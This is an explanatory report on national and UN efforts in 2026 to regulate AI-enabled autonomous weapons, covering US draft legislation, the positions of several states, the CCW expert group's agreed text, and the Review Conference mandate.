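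According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would essentially ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The strength of the ban depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The requirement to keep target-selection records may be more useful in practice, because investigators could use them to find out how a turret had classified its target before a wrongful shot. The quality of testing would also depend on funding. The draft gives an important role to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

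Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon establish or revise rules for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influences" decisions on the use of force. These rules would cover the software at Ivy Sting 2 that marked a tank as hostile and passed the target to soldiers coordinating artillery. The Army could argue that the present directive doesn't cover such software because it isn't a weapon system. Unless the House version defines material influence, it could also cover many harmless programs.

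Neither committee's proposal is law. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. On 14 July, a motion to begin debate on the Senate bill had failed because it received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against. Staff from the two committees have since been negotiating a compromise. Around 2 December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* said those talks were in their final stretch. It is not public whether the compromise still includes the rules on human judgment.

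If Congress doesn't finish the bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire and Congress would have to start again with a new one. The provisions might then have a better chance of passing, since the Democrats will control both chambers and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. But a new bill would take months, and the Pentagon could change its directive in the meantime.

### Britain, France, Israel, China and Russia

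None of these five states appears to have published an order on target selection as detailed as the American directive. They have published different kinds of documents, so comparing the wording alone would be misleading.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a June 2022 policy from Britain's Ministry of Defence, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can be live supervision or setting a weapon's limits beforehand. The policy therefore rules out a turret that nobody has constrained but, much like the American standard, could allow one that fires unsupervised in an empty desert. In 2024 the ministry added *Dependable AI in Defence*, a directive to its own staff on managing the risks of AI. The directive has more force inside the ministry than the 2022 policy, but it deals with AI in general and doesn't set a test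 for approving a shot.

Press reports in June 2026 suggested that Britain might let AI choose targets. This would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the 2022 policy never required a person to choose each one. Dropping the requirement for human involvement would be a real change, but press reports are not enough to establish that the ministry has done so.

France sets its limit at full autonomy. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in a speech that France refused to entrust decisions of life and death to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond human control. A minister's speech is easier to abandon than a standing order. The Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion gave the position more detail, but the committee only advises the minister.

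Israel has published no comparable directive on autonomy. When journalists reported on the Lavender system in April 2024, the Israeli military replied that such systems are tools for analysts, who must independently check that a target meets the requirements of international law and of the military's own orders. The reply implies that binding internal orders exist, but outsiders can't read them, so the public has only the military's assurance. The reply also concerned intelligence staff selecting targets, not a gun on a vehicle.

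China's public documents mostly address other governments. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged states to keep weapon systems under human control. The paper is a diplomatic statement, and China has not published any orders that apply the principle to its own tank crews or drone units. If such orders exist, outside observers cannot tell whether a Chinese turret complies with them.

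Russia has told the UN talks that in 2022 its defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Russia also holds that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, which leaves its forces a great deal of freedom. Some of the V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no means of communicating with an operator. If those drones choose their own targets, either the concept doesn't require anyone to be able to stop an attack, or the forces using the drones aren't following it.

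## The UN talks and the text agreed in September 2026

Governments with very different national rules have spent more than a decade trying to agree on common ones in Geneva, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapon systems. In November the member states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

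### Agreement by consensus

The CCW has 128 member states, and a decision passes only if none of them objects. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes this as an effective veto for every state. A delegation can also hold up a meeting over procedure. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, reports that states have refused to confirm the rules of procedure and blocked observers from taking part.

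Diplomats put up with this mainly because the convention includes the major military powers. Singapore made the argument at a preparatory meeting a week after the GGE finished, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It shared the hope for binding rules, but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed out. (The UN makes such transcripts by automatic speech recognition and doesn't treat them as official records, so a quoted word may be slightly off.)

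The 2008 ban on cluster munitions supports Singapore's point. A group of states negotiated it outside the CCW, and neither Russia nor the United States joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would give its members a common standard, but it would not restrain the armies of states that stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations to begin, also warned against moving them to another forum.

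### Three years of drafting

The GGE dates from 2016 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Its 2023 report already contained some of the later ideas. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group concluded that states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, train its operators adequately, and not deploy it if it can't comply with international law.

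Later in 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegations argued. They spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years, and held many informal meetings as well.

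By December 2025 the text had five parts, which delegates called boxes. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in this version the chair moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the box on existing law to the box on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, and removed a definition of "lethal". Some observers objected to a paragraph that let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures, because it could have become a loophole.

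UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text from June 2026, a draft report from July and a revised draft from 3 September. The chair presented that last draft with a day and a half left. He had deleted a paragraph, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" in it because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things, and Belgium and Brazil also regretted losing it.

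On the evening of 4 September, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. According to Human Rights Watch, the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, but officially the group adopted its report by consensus on the 4th.

### What paragraph 25 covers

Paragraph 25 of the report describes the weapons it covers, using what the chair called a "working characterization". The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had described them as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Acheson reports that some observers had objected to "identify" because it might narrow the characterization. For example, a manufacturer could argue that people had already identified the target when they loaded its description into the weapon.

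A few hours before adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph. The UN transcript of that session contains his two main points.

He began with the words "is capable of", which govern the whole description. It therefore covers systems according to what they can do, not the purpose they were designed for or their primary function. The group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it. Whether a system is "lethal" under the paragraph depends on its effects.

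He then explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which sets the limit of the description. It means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people specify only a category and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the system is still a lethal autonomous weapon.

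American officials had made a similar distinction years earlier. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a US statement to the group, treats it as a separate case when an operator activates a weapon without expressly intending to strike a specific target or group of targets. The Pentagon's directive also distinguishes a formation of tanks from a model of tank. The United States could therefore accept the chair's reading without changing how it classifies its own weapons.

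The chair's reading of the paragraph has less authority than the paragraph itself because it is not part of the agreed wording. Nobody challenged it when he invited comments. Colombia and Ireland later called it an interpretive declaration, and Colombia wants future work to build on it. A state that dislikes the reading could still argue in the next round that it had agreed only to the paragraph.

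### Three vehicles under the chair's reading

The table applies this reading to three designs. The verdicts follow from the chair's explanation and are not rulings by the group.

| Design | What people choose | Lethal autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| A tank turret whose software shows possible targets, but whose gun fires only when the gunner selects one and pulls the trigger | Each target | No |
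| A turret with a manual mode and an automatic one, which an army bought to shoot down drones | Each target in manual mode; a category in automatic mode | Yes |
| A ground robot that searches a valley for anything it labels "armoured vehicle" and fires without a radio link | A category and an area | Yes |

The description does not cover the tank turret, even if its gunner has only three seconds to approve a cropped picture. The text's provisions on control would therefore not apply to one of the clearest cases of poor control, although the ordinary law of war would still apply.

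It is also unclear when a turret becomes "capable" of firing by itself. Suppose the tank turret could do so once a firing rule was added to its software. If it already counts as capable, the description could cover a large share of modern turrets. If it doesn't, an army can keep the turret outside the description until it installs the update. The sensible solution is to judge the turret as it is currently built and programmed, and again after each important change. But this requires reviewing modified systems, and the group dropped the provision for that, among others.

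The description is based on capability rather than purpose, so the owner of the two-mode turret can't exclude the turret by calling it defensive or by pointing out that it was meant for drones. The chair added that the description includes any system with the capability "when" it is used, so the turret apparently stays covered even when it is switched to manual. That is a little odd, since in manual mode it works just like the tank turret. But the description only determines which weapons the rest of the text applies to, and doesn't prohibit any of them.

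The ground robot is the easiest case unless its orders change. Suppose scouts find six tanks beside a bridge and an officer sends the robot to attack those six. People have determined the group, which seems to take the attack outside the description. But the robot is still capable of searching for targets by category, and the chair said that capability governs everything. He asked delegations to read the sentences "together and consistently", but that doesn't settle which one prevails here.

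The exception is probably best read as covering only systems that can't go beyond the group people have determined. Otherwise, whether a weapon fit the description would depend on each order it was given. A classifier that recognises only types of vehicle could rarely meet that condition.

### Control and human judgment

Delegations argued longest about the role of people. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgment and control". The chair changed this to "control and human judgment", a small change that moves the word "human" away from "control". The reasons are in another transcript with the same title, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

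Israel supported the change because the old phrase suggested that a person must control the weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment by designing the weapon, setting limits on it, planning a mission and deciding to activate it. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls that keep an attack lawful. It said that a person judges the expected effects of an attack, as Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires, and then acts on that judgment through measures applied to the weapon and its surroundings.

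Singapore opposed an Irish proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where an incoming missile leaves only seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to requiring intervention in every case, but it would not justify dropping the requirement for a robot that watches a road for an hour.

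Panama preferred the original order, partly because someone has to be legally responsible if a weapon breaks the law. Greece also preferred it but accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but insisted that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

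Under the adopted report, complying with the law that applies in armed conflict requires control and human judgment. Italy's summary adds that people can exercise them directly or indirectly. "Indirectly" can be read broadly. A commander who switches on an automatic turret for 20 minutes in an empty desert could meet the requirement by limiting the time and place. A commander who does the same near a village could perhaps meet it too, if he argues that he judged the risk beforehand. Bangladesh had warned during the debate that indirect control could become merely remote or procedural.

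The practical measures should narrow that room. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, lists those in the draft at that point:

- a responsible chain of command that oversees the weapon's use;
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
- an assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters; and
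- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

States disagreed about whether these measures were obligations. Canada thought the right measures depended on the context and did not think states had to take all of them. The ICRC considered all of them necessary and a bare minimum, since the draft set no maximum area or time. Norway later complained that the adopted report lists only some of the measures needed to keep humans in control, and that the group had dropped the requirement for a human to authorise material changes to mission and target parameters.

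### Prohibitions, training and accountability

The report keeps what diplomats call a two-tier structure, in which some autonomous weapons are prohibited outright and states regulate the rest. States disagree about how much of the prohibitions remains. France found them clear, but Brazil said that the group had diluted them and that the text fails to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

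Both can be right, because a prohibition can be clear and still add little. Human Rights Watch describes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which armies are already barred from using. The ICRC likewise found that the report mostly restates general principles without turning them into guidance for people who develop and use these weapons. None of the three vehicles in the table would become illegal just because it fits the description.

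The measures to reduce risk could matter more to engineers. According to the chair, they apply at various stages of a weapon's life and are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An earlier draft would have had states ensure that understanding, but the chair changed this because nobody can guarantee that a person has understood something. The new wording is more realistic, but an army could claim to meet it when an engineer at headquarters understands the classifier and the crew do not.

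The requirement still affects screen design and crew training, since a label and a score alone would hardly give a crew that understanding. Acheson reports that some observers had already criticised the December draft for treating training, testing and legal reviews as recommendations.

At one stage the draft no longer required simulations used in testing to be "realistic", and Australia asked the group to restore the word, according to a United Nations transcript. Realism matters for classifiers because detectors trained only on synthetic images can perform badly on real ones.

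The report affirms that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines. The chair had cut the draft text on this subject to its "essence" so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs. France wants experts to keep working on how accountability would operate in practice.

### What the group cut and who pressed for it

In the last week of talks, the text lost the paragraph on manufacturing and several ideas that had long been in it. Human Rights Watch lists the deletion of references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Ireland adds legal reviews after a system has been modified, and says most CCW members still consider the deleted parts relevant and urgent.

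These losses are serious for a vehicle with a classifier. Predictability means the army can know in advance what the gun will fire at, and traceability means investigators can later find out why it fired. People choose the categories, the training images and often the threshold during design and development. The group did keep a provision on reducing bias, according to Norway.

Human Rights Watch also says the group narrowed the text from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. That may be slightly too strong, because the chair and Brazil both describe the standard as international law "applicable in armed conflict", which could include other rules. Panama had argued during the debate that international humanitarian law isn't the only branch that applies in war.

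Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. Austria said only that "a few delegations" had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The public transcripts show only part of this, because the group discussed the paragraphs on human control in informal sessions. They show the American delegation saying on 3 September that its main remaining concern was whether the text stated the law accurately, and Israel asking for a direct reference to applicable international humanitarian law instead of international law in general. Russia and the United States probably had the most influence, but the cuts should therefore not all be attributed to them.

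### What the main states want and why

States that want a treaty argue that more discussion won't resolve the remaining disputes. Austria fears a "myriad" of national interpretations that would undermine the law. New Zealand wants common obligations in a durable form. Norway proposed a mix of prohibitions, regulations and guidelines, with a binding instrument as one aim. It thought delegations could use the negotiations to settle what the group had left out. Mexico argued that the law has to develop as quickly as the technology.

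Russia considers existing law sufficient. At the preparatory meeting it said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It called human control an important element but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. This position is consistent, but it would leave other states with no agreed standard for objecting to a drone that nobody can call back.

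The United States praised both the description of the weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment. It wanted the group to keep working out how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified systems. It asked that the group be given more than one year, more sessions a year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. These requests are reasonable for a difficult subject, but they would also postpone any binding rule. Panama, by contrast, suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat its discussions.

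In a brief statement, China welcomed the report, supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. According to the Lieber Institute's article, China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation. China said nothing at the preparatory meeting that narrowed the range of possible interpretations.

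Britain wanted a mandate that built on the report and preserved the consensus, and did not ask for a treaty. Israel stressed that the report leaves open the form of any future agreement. India opposed stigmatising new technologies, pointed out that states face different security situations and asked for enough time to keep deliberating.

Türkiye was the most explicit about what it was *not* agreeing to. Just before the final evening session it put a long statement on record, which the United Nations transcript gives in full. Its main understandings were these:

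- The elements create no new legal obligations, and "must" refers only to obligations that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.
- Each state carries out legal reviews according to its own obligations.
- Accepting the text does not mean accepting that it reflects customary law.
- "Control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control.
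- A weapon may still perform autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised.
- The text doesn't restrict legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data.

Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. A state can thus join a consensus in the CCW while recording that the agreed text changes nothing for its own forces. The understanding about self-protection could matter for armed vehicles because it might cover an automatic turret that fires at whatever it classifies as a threat to its vehicle.

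### The different counts of supporters

Campaigners and news reports give very different numbers of states in favour of new rules, mostly because they are counting different things.

Before the group's last session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the session, there were 76, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of these belong to the CCW and make up about 55% of its members, but the CCW does not decide by majority vote.

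In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on the subject. The committee deals with disarmament, includes all UN members and decides by majority. The ICRC, quoted in News's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), describes the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. A state could support that call and still prefer a non-binding instrument. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states either, so the vote put pressure on the CCW without instructing it.

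According to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, the Guardian reported in November that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, even though it has tested autonomous weapons in the war. At the Review Conference, only seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

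| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 7 | Countries that proposed negotiations on a binding agreement at the Review Conference |
| 47 | States behind a joint statement that Brazil delivered at the GGE's last session |
| 76 | States that had declared themselves ready to negotiate, 70 of them CCW members |
| More than 100 | States in favour of a new treaty, according to the Guardian |
| 163 | States that supported the First Committee's resolution, according to the ICRC |

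The 163 are the best evidence of broad support for some kind of action. But the few states that object matter more than any of these numbers for predicting what the CCW will do.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. The seventh met in Geneva from 16 November until the morning of the 21st. The GGE had recommended that the conference endorse the group's elements and decide its next steps by consensus. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

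The conference gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the participants settled on "develop". The same report says that most countries supported a binding agreement and that Russia and the United States opposed one. The Guardian, as relayed by LB.ua, reported that Russia dragged out the proceedings.

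Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The new mandate requires the group to produce an instrument, rather than formulate elements of one as before. The group must also address the instrument's legal force, which it could avoid under its earlier mandate.

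But the states that objected to "negotiate" can object again in 2028, and have already shown they can remove provisions that most members want. The decision places no new restriction on any weapon. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. Meanwhile, US Army guidance calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, so some of these vehicles may be in service before the group finishes its work.
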